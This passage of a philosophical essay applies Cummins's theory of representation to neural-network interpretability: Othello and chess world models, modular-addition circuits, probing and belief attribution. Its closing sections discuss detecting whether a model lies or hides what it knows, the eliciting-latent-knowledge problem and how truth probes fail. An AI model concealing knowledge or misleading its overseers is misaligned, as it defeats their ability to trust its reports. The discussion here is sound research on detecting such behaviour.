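The natural repair is to take the rule from how the system generally reads the scheme. The chess machine always treats the entry in row 1, column 7 as the same square, so we can't reorder the squares to make one wrong grid count as correct. Content would then depend on use, which Cummins wanted to avoid. But it would depend only on how the system generally uses the scheme, so any particular use could still be wrong. If the consumer supplies the rule, though, isomorphism may contribute little to determining content. Shea raises this doubt about Millikan's theory in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*.

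### Networks trained on board games

Neural networks trained on board games are a good test of these ideas, because the rules determine the position exactly. In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over lines of each other's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2023), trained a transformer to predict the next move from a list of the moves so far, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could still recover from its activations which squares were empty, black or white. When the researchers edited the activations so that the probes gave a different board, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board. This worked even for boards that no game could reach.

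That study used non-linear probes. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that linear probes also work well if they look for "mine" (belonging to the player whose turn it is) and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". This illustrates Millikan's point about reading rules. The same activations fit the board under either labelling, once we know whose turn it is, but the network's later layers can use the "mine" and "yours" reading more directly.

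Adam Karvonen obtained similar results for chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), with a network trained on transcripts of human games. The network's activations also contained an estimate of how skilled the players were. Karvonen could make the network win more often by changing that estimate.

Suppose a probe shows one disc on the Othello board as the wrong colour, but the legal moves would be the same either way. Whether the network has made an error depends on what the representation's target is. Nobody wrote a variable called CURRENT_POSITION for the network, so something else has to determine the target.

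The training objective might determine the target. Training rewarded the Othello network only for its predictions, and in one version of the experiment the games consisted of random legal moves, so the network could do no better than work out which moves were legal. If the target is whatever the network needed to represent for that, the wrong disc is not an error. This is close to the view Cummins rejected, that the target is what a system must represent to succeed. It also faces the same problem as in the frog example. Representing the whole board would have earned the same reward as representing just enough of it to find the legal moves, so the objective doesn't determine which of them is the target.

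The later layers that use the state are a better candidate, and the closest thing in a network to the rest of the chess program. If they treat the state as a record of every square, its target is the whole position, and the wrong disc is an error even though it does no harm on this move. The editing experiments support this reading, since changing a disc had the consequences it would have on a real board. But when Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to output the board, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), the boards the networks got wrong often allowed the same next moves as the true ones. This suggests that the networks track something coarser than the position, although the further training may have changed what they track.

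The designer's purpose gives different answers again, most obviously in chess. Suppose the network recognises a weak player and predicts that player's next blunder. The prediction is correct by the training objective, which was to predict what people play, but the same move is an error if the designer wanted a strong opponent. In both cases, the network may have represented the board and the player's skill accurately. The designer's purpose gives the move a different target, but it gives us no reason to say that the network has misrepresented the position.

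The distinction between content and target also helps with the line-breaking model's response to the string "@@". That response can be described as a miscount or as a correct count from a different starting point. Both descriptions can assign the state the same content, a certain number, and differ only about its target. Later parts of the circuit use this number to work out how much room is left on the line, which gives the right result only if the count began where the line did. So if the later layers determine the target, the model made an error in the "aluminum" passage, where "@@" did not begin a line.

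## Whether the content depends on an observer

To say that the line-breaking model miscounted after "@@", we had to say which number its state stood for and what that number was for. Someone might object that both claims come from us, not from the model. A banknote is money only because people treat it as money, whereas its weight doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Philosophers call properties like being money observer-relative. Cummins's 1989 theory seems to make content observer-relative too, because it lets a state mean whatever a suitable interpretation assigns to it.

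### Four claims

The objection can mean at least four things, and the three-state device shows how they differ. The first is that the lights stand for numbers only if somebody reads them as numbers. The second is that a light has content only relative to a function we take the device to simulate, so the same light can be the wrong answer to one problem and the right answer to another. The third is that content depends on what we want to explain, since numbers help explain how the device does sums but not why its battery runs down. The fourth is that two interpretations can disagree about what a light stands for and be equally correct.

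Only the claim that content needs a reader makes content depend on an observer. A ship's speed is relative to something, such as the shore or another ship, but its speed relative to the shore would be the same with nobody on board. A plank's length can be given as 1 metre or as about 3.28 feet, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion.

John Searle claims in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) and *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that computation depends on an observer. On his view, physics describes masses and charges but no zeros and ones. A voltage is a zero only because somebody assigns it that value, so a system computes only relative to someone who treats it as computing. Searle's best-known example of this is a wall that runs a word processor. He thought a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but that computation would still depend on an observer.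 He was criticizing computational theories of mind in general. Steven Horst's *Symbols, Computation* (2012), another critique of such theories, rejects the idea that symbols could have a syntax or semantics without conventions. That also makes symbols depend on people, though more on a shared practice than on any one act of interpretation.

Critics usually object that, on theories based on isomorphism, a representation can have several correct contents. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, gives the example of a car's registration whose letters are isomorphic to those of a dog's name, although neither represents the other. Sprevak is criticising William Ramsey, who defends a theory close to Cummins's, but the point applies to any account that gets content from isomorphism alone.

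Cummins makes the remaining claims himself. In *Interpretational Semantics* he holds that content is relative to the function simulated, and that a model can be adequate for some purposes and not for others. He also accepts that a system has many correct interpretations. He denies that content needs a reader and that the other claims undermine his account.

### A mapping that nobody has found

Cummins requires only that a suitable interpretation exist, even if nobody has thought of it. An adding machine buried for centuries keeps its ability to add, and if two archaeologists propose different readings of its display, one of them can be wrong. Similarly, researchers studied networks that multiply modulo 113 before anyone renumbered the inputs by their logarithms, and the pattern this revealed was already there.

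This seems to me a good but incomplete answer to the claim that content needs a reader. Some mapping exists for almost anything, so Cummins has to add that the interpretation must be direct, and he admits that directness looks subjective. If "direct" meant "easy for people like us", content would not need an actual reader, but it would still depend on what sort of reader we had in mind. A measure of how much the machine shortens the work of finding a sum would avoid this because it wouldn't depend on anyone's abilities, but nobody has such a measure for neural networks.

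Another passage in the chapter gives the observer a smaller role. A recipe turns eggs into hollandaise sauce, much as a program turns inputs into outputs. Cummins thinks eggs could be symbols, and that they aren't only because no one and nothing treats them as standing for anything else. He says we call the objects of a computation representations when it is important to see the computation as an instance of something else. Presumably it is important to whoever is explaining the computation. But this only describes when we use the word "representation", and a correspondence can hold whether or not anyone finds it important.

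### Two readings of one device

On the usual reading of the three-state device, $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for 0, 1 and 2. Suppose we swap the meanings of $b$ and $c$.

| What the device does | $b=1$, $c=2$ | $b=2$, $c=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a \cdot a = a$ | $0+0=0$ | $0+0=0$ |
| $a \cdot b = b$ | $0+1=1$ | $0+2=2$ |
| $a \cdot c = c$ | $0+2=2$ | $0+1=1$ |
| $b \cdot b = c$ | $1+1=2$ | $2+2=1$ |
| $b \cdot c = a$ | $1+2=0$ | $2+1=0$ |
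| $c \cdot c = b$ | $2+2=1$ | $1+1=2$ |

Every line is still correct modulo 3, and the new mapping is as simple as the old one, so directness gives no reason to prefer either. The other four ways to assign the three numbers to the three letters fail because they don't assign 0 to $a$. Since $a \cdot a = a$, $a$ must stand for a number that gives itself when added to itself, and only 0 does that.

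The network that adds modulo 113 has more rivals. Pick any number $u$ from 1 to 112, and let the symbol for $n$ stand for $un$ instead. Addition survives, because

$$ua + ub = u(a+b),$$

and since 113 is prime, no two symbols end up with the same number. These 112 readings, one of which is the original, are the only ones that work. Once we decide what the symbol for 1 stands for, addition settles the rest, since 2 is 1 + 1, 3 is 2 + 1, and so on. This is a lot of readings, but the number of ways to assign 113 numbers to 113 symbols has 185 digits, so the structure of addition has already excluded nearly all of them.

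If we may read the answers differently from the inputs, we can also add a constant $s$ to every input and $2s$ to every answer. This gives $112 \times 113 = 12{,}656$ readings in total.

The frequencies in our description of the network's method depend on which reading we choose. Nanda and colleagues found wheels with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we relabel by doubling every number, the wheel that turned 14 places for each unit now turns 7, and the five values become 7, 39, 36, 21 and 26. (For 35, half of $35+113$ is 74, and turning 74 places forward is the same as turning 39 back.) But on every reading there are five wheels, and the network adds angles on each of them.

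The obvious way to choose among the 112 readings is to use the labels. The researchers' code assigns each symbol a number, and only one reading matches all of those numbers. If we have to read inputs and answers the same way, one label is enough to identify that reading, as long as it isn't the label for 0. If we may read them differently, we need the labels of two inputs.

But the labels are in the code and not in the network, which receives 113 symbols with no numerical order. Suppose Nanda and colleagues had doubled every label before making the training data. The right answer for each pair of symbols would still have been the same symbol. They would have trained the same network on the same data, so nothing in the network or its training favours one labelling over the other. We know from the labels which reading is ours, but the content here does depend on a convention, as it does in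 Horst's account of symbols.

The more a system does with its symbols, the fewer interpretations fit them. Suppose the network also multiplied modulo 113, using the same symbols. Multiplying by 1 leaves every number unchanged, but if we reinterpret each symbol as standing for double its original number, the symbol for 1 stands for 2, and multiplying by 2 changes every number except 0. Only the original interpretation then fits both operations. Language models use numerals to add, multiply, date events and count things, so simple relabelling is unlikely to give a plausible alternative interpretation of their number features.

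This doesn't exclude readings in which the symbols stand for something other than numbers. We can read $a$, $b$ and $c$ as no turn, a third of a turn and two thirds of a turn, and the device then combines rotations. Cummins's own example uses Gödel numbering, which gives every expression its own number. A system that simulates one function also simulates a second, which relates the code numbers of the expressions for the first function's inputs to those for its outputs. The second function may interest no one, but Cummins can't deny that the system simulates it.

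### Does cheap content do any harm?

Cummins accepts that, on his theory, it takes little for something to have content. He replies that an adding machine also simulates other functions, and that this doesn't weaken the explanation of how it adds.

The worn device, in which pressing $c$ twice turns on $c$ instead of $b$, is a good test of this. On the usual reading, it gives 2 + 2 = 2, and the right answer is 1. If we exchange the meanings of $b$ and $c$, it gives 1 + 1 = 1, and the right answer is 2. On both readings, the device makes a mistake when $c$ is pressed twice, though which sum it gets wrong depends on the reading. Any relabelling that preserves addition puts the mistake in the same place, so having several contents of this sort is as harmless as being able to measure length in metres or feet.

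But if we change the function to one on which 2 + 2 *is* 2, the worn device has made no mistake, so the 1989 reply doesn't settle whether the device is working.

Cummins wondered whether the reply was fair to his opponents. A covariance theorist could give the same reply about an animal's cat-detecting state that sometimes responds to small dogs. The state varies more closely with "cat or small dog" than with "cat", but the theorist could say it represents cats because we are trying to explain how the animal deals with cats. Cummins had some sympathy with this, but he suspected that covariance theorists had wanted to avoid making content relative to what we are trying to explain.

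Choosing what to explain isn't especially subjective, because the choice affects which facts are relevant but not whether they are true. A doctor explaining why a patient is short of breath will mention different facts from one explaining why the patient is in pain. The same holds for content, as long as whoever asks what a state represents can say which capacity they want explained.

### Choosing a content by its use

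A natural way to reduce the number of simulations is to count only those the system actually uses. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske both propose something like this. On their view, a state's content is whichever of the things it could represent fits its function in the larger system. The hollandaise example makes the proposal attractive, because eggs seem to fall short as symbols only in that nothing uses them that way.

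Cummins argues that considering how the system uses a simulation adds no new kind of constraint. Suppose one part of a system simulates a function $f$. The system uses that simulation when the results go into a further step, which simulates another function $h$. We can describe the two steps together as one larger computation. Asking how the system uses the first step is then the same as asking how to interpret the larger computation, which is the problem we started with.

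We can try this on the three-state device. Suppose its light controls a second device that adds the result to itself. If we exchange $b$ and $c$ throughout, the second device still doubles its input, so this use doesn't rule out the exchanged interpretation. Now suppose the second device multiplies the result by itself instead. When the light is $b$, the second device also shows $b$, because $1 \times 1 = 1$. After the exchange, that line becomes $2 \times 2 = 2$, which is false, so use can rule out a rival interpretation. Cummins allows for this when he says that the constraint is not trivial "by any means", but he denies that it leaves only one interpretation. Readings that involve rotations or Gödel numbers are still available.

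Cummins has a separate argument against appeals to evolution. If two interpretations assign different but isomorphic contents to a robot, both describe the same physical structure, and natural selection can act only on that structure. He imagines one robot that "thinks" it is simulating a function of numbers and another that "thinks" it is simulating processes in its surroundings. If the two are otherwise alike, they will be equally good at picking up rubbish.

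This argument proves less than Cummins wants. It shows that selection can't favour a robot for having one content rather than the other, if we describe only what is inside the robot. But the explanation of why the robot picks up rubbish has to mention where the rubbish is. If someone moves the rubbish, the robot needs a different internal state, although the numbers themselves haven't changed. A theory of content can use this connection between the internal state and the rubbish's location to exclude the numerical reading.

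In the chapter that follows *Interpretational Semantics*, Cummins denies that including the environment makes content unique. The organism and its surroundings form a larger system, which will also have several interpretations, even if they are harder to find. He also doubts that there is one best way to describe the surroundings. Physics describes the animal and the world as a single network of causes, but it has no terms for cats or shirts. This seems right, and it explains which rival interpretations are hard to exclude. Contact with the environment excludes contents unrelated to the animal's life, such as Gödel numbers, but it does much less to separate flies from small dark specks where the two usually occur together.

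### Simulation as a part of the mechanism

Ramsey adopts Cummins's method of asking what representation explains in a given theory. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, he adds that in some theories it explains nothing, a possibility Cummins hadn't mentioned. Ptolemy needed solid spheres to keep the stars in place as they circled the Earth. Copernicus didn't need them, because in his system the Earth turned instead, but he kept them anyway. Ramsey thinks that many newer theories of the mind, including those based on neural networks, similarly keep representations that explain nothing.

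But Ramsey (2009), in *Two notions of representation in the classical computational framework*, argues that some representations play a real explanatory role, including data structures that serve as elements of a model or simulation. Suppose a rat finds its way through a maze using an internal structure that matches the maze. The match helps explain why the rat succeeds, and the structure steers the rat whether or not a scientist is watching.

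On Ramsey's view, a structure represents what it matches only if something uses it that way. Driftwood on an empty beach might happen to trace the route to a nearby lake, but it isn't a map until someone uses it as one. In the rat's case, the user is the rat. According to Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, Ramsey uses the same idea to answer the objection about multiple contents. The rat's structure may be isomorphic to many things, but it represents this maze because this is the maze the rat is running through.

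Sprevak thinks that Ramsey has not defeated the objection, and that he didn't need isomorphism to fix content. We can explain an animal's success by its internal models and still hold that causes or history give those models their content. Ramsey's own answer suggests that Sprevak is right. It excludes a similar maze in another laboratory because the rat has never been there, which is a fact about causes. The answer is also limited, because if longer corridors always take the rat more steps, being in this maze doesn't settle whether the structure represents distance or number of steps.

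Tonneau objects that no internal structure is a representation. A key is isomorphic to its lock, people use it to open the door, and it works because of the isomorphism, but it doesn't represent the lock. Tonneau argues that we can use one thing to represent another only if we know something about the other thing independently, as people knew about heat and cold before they had thermometers. On Ramsey's theory, the rat knows the maze only through its internal map, so it can't use the map to represent the maze.

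Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, set out conditions for representation. The structure must correspond to something relevant to the task, and the correspondence must guide what the system does. The system must also be able to use the structure away from the thing itself, as when a rat plans a route in advance, and to detect and correct a mismatch. A key doesn't meet these conditions, since it doesn't change its shape when it fails to turn. None of these conditions refers to an observer. Tonneau might still refuse to call a structure that meets them a representation, but he agrees that the isomorphism is explanatory, and the isomorphism is what Cummins needed.

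Egan instead treats this kind of content as an explanatory gloss that helps us connect a computation with the capacity we want to understand, but is not part of the computational theory itself.

### Whether the 1996 theory does better

In his 1996 book, Cummins argued that a representation's content depends on its own structure. If that worked, content wouldn't depend on a reader, a function, or what we want explained. It still wouldn't be unique, since a slit in a card fits many mazes, but Cummins thinks only the fit with the target matters. But as Millikan points out, an object has a definite structure only under some rule for reading it. A single light on the three-state device has no parts that could match the parts of a number, so it depends on such a rule even more than a map does.

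The relativity that Cummins removed from content reappears in the target. A target depends on the function of some mechanism, and in his 1975 account a part has a function only relative to an analysis of something the whole can do. This relativity is mild, because although we choose to explain how the chess machine picks its moves, it is a fact about the machine that its later steps use a certain grid as the current position. So the 1996 theory improves on the earlier one for chess machines and rats, where something in the system or its surroundings determines what the representation has to fit. An adding machine's target, however, seems to be one set of numbers rather than another only because of the people who use the machine.

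### What interventions can settle

Ramsey thinks that theories based on neural networks mostly don't need representations. Sprevak replies that researchers who study networks also use internal models to explain success. The Othello networks seem to support Sprevak, because editing their internal boards changed the moves they predicted. These networks meet at least the first two of Lee and Calder's conditions. It is more doubtful that they meet the condition about detecting mismatches, because training corrects a network's mistakes but its weights normally stay fixed afterwards.

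Interventions count against Searle's claim about as strongly as any experiment could. Changing the character count inside the line-breaking model changed where it broke the line, and would have done so even if a program had run the experiment and nobody had read the results. Searle could still say that the state is a *symbol* for a number only because we treat it as one, but this wouldn't affect the prediction or the explanation of the newline. The main risk is still that the explanation relies on structure that comes from the researcher's mapping and not from the model.

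Interventions also help with rival functions when the rivals treat some internal state differently. Feucht and colleagues used them to tell that a state in Llama-3.1-8B represented a sum and not a position in the year. Interventions don't help when two functions agree on every state and input tested so far, which was the difficulty with "@@".

Interventions can't determine which capacity we should explain, and they don't need to. One researcher might ask how Llama adds and another why it gets months wrong, but the state in layer 18 represents a sum whichever capacity they want to explain.

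No intervention can rule out the relabelled reading. Suppose we replace the internal state for 50 with the state for 80 in the network that adds modulo 113. If we relabel each number as its double, modulo 113, the same swap replaces 100 with 47. Both readings predict the same output symbol, so the experiment gives us no reason to prefer either. The same is true of any other swap.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues counted the competing explanations of a network trained to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. They first searched for circuits that reproduce the network's behaviour on their own, and found 85 that got every answer right. They then asked which logic gates the neurons in each circuit could stand for, and found about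 536 acceptable interpretations per circuit on average. They also started from candidate algorithms and used causal alignment to test whether parts of the network carried them out. Several different algorithms passed, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the network.

Some competing accounts of which logic gates a network computes differ only in how they label the neurons' states. Suppose one neuron is high when at least one input is true, and another is high when both are. The output should be true when the first is high and the second is low. If we read "high" as "true", the first neuron computes OR. If we read "high" as "false" for that neuron alone, it computes NOR, and so does the output neuron. Both readings describe the same process, and swapping the first neuron's state has the same effect under both.

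The 85 circuits pose a different problem, because they imply that different parts of the network perform the task. A circuit can get every answer right on its own even if the intact network doesn't rely on it. Deleting parts of the intact network may narrow the choice, unless another part takes over. The total of roughly 45,000 combinations doesn't show that every explanation is acceptable, since XOR's two inputs allow only four cases, too few to rule out much. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Several may do equally well if we want only to predict and control the network, but if we think understanding requires the one correct explanation, we will need stricter criteria than the ones they tested.

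## From what a network represents to what it knows

Even if everyone agreed on how to interpret a network, it might still be unclear what the network knows. Cummins's calculators represent numbers without believing anything about them. But people often want to know what a model believes, for example because they suspect it of lying. Lying means asserting what you believe to be false, so a system without beliefs could mislead people but couldn't lie to them. Williams and colleagues treat it as an open question whether today's leading models have the mental states that lying requires.

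### What a belief adds to a representation

On Cummins's 1996 account, a belief consists of a representation, a target and a role. Suppose a system has a storage location for the sound it is hearing, and puts a representation of a bell there. Cummins calls this applying the representation to the target. The result is a belief if the system can draw conclusions from it and give it up when evidence counts against it. If the system instead treated it as a goal, it would want to hear a bell.

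Evidence can support or undermine the application of a representation, but not the representation itself. If a system applies its representation of a bell to a sound that turns out to be a telephone, it should stop applying the representation to that sound but keep it for the next time a bell rings. As Cummins points out, a representation can be accurate or useful, but only an attitude such as a belief can be justified.

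The system believes that it is hearing a bell, but it represents only a bell. The rest of the belief's content comes from how the system uses whatever is in that location. Lasting beliefs could work the same way. If a system had a location for the properties of Socrates and stored representations of "Greek" and "philosopher" there, it would believe that Socrates was a Greek philosopher without containing anything like that sentence. Cummins doubts that people have a location for Socrates, but he uses the example to show that we can't infer which representations a system has from what it believes.

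The reverse inference fails too. A feature for Texas might be active in a language model because the text mentions Texas, because the model is about to name it, or because someone has just denied that a city is there. To attribute a belief to the model, we also have to know what it is applying the feature to and how later steps use the result.

### Following a rule without believing it

Daniel Dennett reported a programmer's complaint about a rival's chess program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This description predicted the program's moves well, although the program contained no statement of such a policy. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) agrees that the system could have this information and that the information could help explain its play. But he denies that the system therefore believes it, and describes several ways a system can have information that it doesn't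 represent.

The information may lie in the order of the steps. Suppose the program evaluates moves by its least valuable pieces first, and evaluates queen moves only if no other move scores well enough. Its designers meant the scoring for the later stages of the game, so it favours aggressive moves. Few of these are available in the opening, so the program moves its queen too soon.

The information may also lie partly in the surroundings. Suppose the program uses poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents' responses force it to bring out the queen to protect its knights. Cummins remarks that early use of the queen is then really the opponent's goal.

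Finally, the program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, bring out the queen". Even then, Cummins says, the machine executes the rule without believing it, much as a rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, stretch". The programmer believed that the queen should come out early. The machine does represent the positions of the pieces, because other instructions make it build and store a record of them.

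Cummins gives three necessary conditions for calling something a system's knowledge or belief, but doesn't claim that they are sufficient. A representation must exist in the system while the system runs, be available as a premise in reasoning, and be open to assessment in light of evidence. These conditions are strict, and Cummins accepts that a skill can stop being knowledge in this sense once it becomes automatic. A novice repairer works out from a belief about unplugged appliances that the plug needs checking, whereas a skilled one who checks it without thinking may be following an instruction.

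He was writing about ordinary programs, but the distinction seems to carry over to neural networks. A trained network's weights determine what it does with an input, as a program's instructions do. If a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", its weights may simply connect the phrase to the word. By Cummins's standard, that connection is not a belief about the tower. A better candidate for a belief would be a state that the weights produce and that later steps can use in reasoning.

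Lindsey and colleagues found such an internal state in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas become active before it produces "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model produced "Sacramento". In later steps, the model evidently treats the state whose features are active as the one that contains Dallas and uses it to find the capital. This is good evidence that the representation serves as a premise. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would revise the premise if the text gave it reason to, so Cummins's third condition needs a separate test.

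### Content that the system cannot use

A system may also represent something without being able to use it. Cummins and four co-authors call this unexploited content in *Representation and unexploited content* (2006). A review of *Teleosemantics*, the book in which the paper appeared, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes their example of a map with contour lines. Someone who doesn't understand contours can learn from the map which village lies north of another, but not which is higher, even though the map represents the heights too.

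The paper uses such cases against teleosemantics, the family of theories in which a state's content depends on what evolution or learning selected it for. According to Cummins and his co-authors, selection can't favour a brain state for carrying a useful content unless the state already carries it. Defenders of teleosemantics can reply that selection favours a useful correspondence, which becomes content only when it acquires a function. The reviewer adds that a mere correspondence can't explain what happens in cases of error, when the correspondence is missing. Cummins can answer with his earlier distinction between content and target, since a map of one town can explain why someone who used it in another got lost. Much of the remaining dispute is about the word "content". Both sides can agree that a structure may be useful before anything uses it, without having to call that knowledge.

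A probe can also find information that a model hardly uses. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe to find a grammatical property in BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words. They deleted the directions the probe relied on, then repeated the process until no linear probe could find the property. Deleting information about parts of speech made the model's predictions much worse, but deleting information about where phrases begin and end made hardly any difference, even though probes could recover that information well. In general, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model relied on what the probe found.

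Williams and colleagues would say that BERT doesn't represent where phrases begin, because they count something as a representation only if its function is to encode information and so guide behaviour. Cummins could say that the content is there but unexploited. However, he and his co-authors suspect that people overlook unexploited content partly because they confuse representation with indication. A fuel light indicates that the tank is nearly empty by coming on when it is, but unlike a map, it has no further structure to read. A single direction found by a probe looks more like the fuel light, so the probe's success alone doesn't establish unexploited content in Cummins's sense either.

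Further training could provide better evidence. *More about Error* distinguishes between learning a more expressive scheme of representation, learning to use the scheme one already has, and learning to reason better. Learning to read contour lines is an example of the second. To look for this in a network, researchers could freeze its early layers and train only the later ones on a task that requires the information. If the later layers needed very little training, researchers could reasonably conclude that the early layers had already made the information available, whereas with a lot of training the later layers might have learned to work it out themselves.

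The difference matters when people suspect a model of hiding something. Suppose a model recommends software with a serious fault, and a probe can detect the fault from the model's activations. If later layers could have used this information in giving advice, we have some reason to suspect dishonesty. If they couldn't, the model was like the person who can't read contours.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

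Christiano and colleagues pose a problem in which they assume that a model knows something people don't. The model predicts what a camera in a vault containing a diamond will show after various sequences of actions, and another program chooses the actions whose predicted video looks best. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look fine. To predict the video accurately, the model may have had to work out that the diamond would be gone.

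Asking the model doesn't solve the problem if nobody has trained it to answer truthfully, and models can also describe themselves wrongly, as Claude did when it explained how it adds. The proposal is to train a *reporter*, which receives the predictor's internal states and a question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People can supply the right answers only in situations they understand, so the reporter has to learn from those. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor represents as true, while a *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video.

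| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond openly | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief leaves a picture in front of the camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can correctly label cases like the first two. The reporters give different answers in the third case, which a person who had only the video would label incorrectly. More examples like the first two therefore don't help.

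*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, identifies the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The predictor might have no state for "diamond", only states for quantities that nobody has named. In the abstract of a talk on the problem, Christiano argues that we would be much of the way to safe deployment if we could solve even the most straightforward cases, in which there is little doubt about what the model knows or how to describe it to a person.

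### Who works out the answer

Cummins didn't write about reporters, but we can apply his view of interpretation to them. A reporter interprets the predictor's states, and in *Interpretational Semantics* he required that the system, not the interpretation, do the computation. The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out the rest itself. Even a correct answer from it is therefore no evidence that the predictor represented the diamond, because the simulator would have done just as well from the predicted video alone.

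That suggests rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on those states. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers such proposals and gives a counterexample. After watching the video, a person would still think several situations possible. The reporter can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of these situations, with the probability the person would give it, and answer as if it were the real one. Its answers then depend on the predictor's state but contain nothing the predictor has worked out. Cummins foresaw a similar trick with the adding machine, in which the display matters only if it shows "5".

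We also can't just choose the simplest reporter. Cummins suggested that directness might depend on how complex the mapping is, but the Alignment Research Center considers cases in which simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's states, so the simplest reporter would be the wrong one. An honest translation might be even harder than reading the base-3 adding machine, which Cummins still accepted. His requirement lets us explain what is wrong with the human simulator, but it doesn't give us a way to train a reporter that avoids the fault.

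There may also be nothing to translate, because the predictor might have learned that certain actions lead to an unchanging picture, without representing what happens to the diamond. The information would then be inexplicit, like the chess program's policy about its queen. A reporter that correctly answered "no" would have inferred that the diamond was gone, not translated this from the predictor.

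Even if the owner of the diamond only wants the right answer, it matters who worked it out, because nobody can check the answer in the most important cases. The owner therefore needs some other reason to trust the reporter. The predictor's success at predicting the video is such a reason if the reporter is translating what the predictor has worked out, but it is much less reassuring if the reporter reaches its own conclusions.

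### Standards for attributing beliefs

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four standards in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). Suppose a probe uses a model's activations to assign a probability to each of many statements. *Accuracy* requires these probabilities to be mostly right on subjects we would expect the model to know about. *Coherence* requires them to be consistent with one another, so a probe that gives 0.9 to "Lyon is in France" and 0.8 to "Lyon is not in France" fails. *Uniformity* requires the same way of reading the activations to work across subjects, and *use* requires the model's output to depend on the internal states the probe reads. Herrmann and Levinstein regard belief as a matter of degree and think no single standard is enough.

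A successful probe may meet only the standard of accuracy. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) tested probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones and found that they often failed on statements containing "not". Such a probe has probably detected something that correlated with truth in its training examples.

Coherence is also easier to achieve than it seems. Collin Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), looked for a model's beliefs without telling the probe which answers were right. For each yes-or-no question, let $p(x^+)$ be the probe's output when the answer given is "yes" and $p(x^-)$ its output when the answer given is "no". They trained the probe to minimise

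$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that this formula does not favor truth over any other way of dividing the questions into two groups. However the groups are chosen, if the probe gives 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" in one group, and the reverse in the other, both terms are zero for every question. In one experiment, they added a fictional person's opinion to each question, and the method often found that opinion instead of the right answer. This resembles the problem of the human simulator, since a model may represent what someone thinks as clearly as it represents the facts.

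The standard of use resembles Cummins's condition that a belief be available as a premise, but his condition is more demanding, because a state might affect a model's output, for example by making it more hesitant, without serving as a premise. His condition about evidence also goes beyond coherence, because a system's beliefs could be perfectly coherent and never change in response to what the system reads.

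David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets a more ambitious aim, which is to explain AI systems by their attitudes to whole propositions. Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a challenge: keeping a record of the relevant attitudes a system has over time. An entry might record that the system believes that the door is locked, or wants it to be. To write such an entry, we have to know how the features for doors and locks combine, as well as find them, and know whether the system believes, wants or merely supposes the result. On Cummins's account, we would also need to know the target, and we shouldn't expect each entry to match a single representation in the network.

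In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz ask about understanding instead of belief, and distinguish three levels of it. A model has conceptual understanding when a feature connects the different ways one thing can appear. It understands the state of the world when it connects such features into facts and tracks changes. It has principled understanding when a compact circuit replaces a store of memorised facts, as in the network that learned to add modulo 113. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* adds that such a circuit must also control the model's output.

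These standards require organisation inside the network, which we can't establish by interpreting its outputs. But they don't require beliefs in Cummins's sense. The network that adds modulo 113 may have a principled understanding of addition even though it only executes its procedure and has no representation of the rule that it could reason from or revise.

When Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month twenty months after October, it often gets the sum, 30, right but the month wrong. Subtracting two years from 30 leaves 6, which is June, so a powerful enough probe could read "June" from the state that represents the sum. But the probe would have to find the remainder itself, which is the step the model got wrong. The model had the correct sum in a form it could use for ordinary addition, but it didn't know the month.
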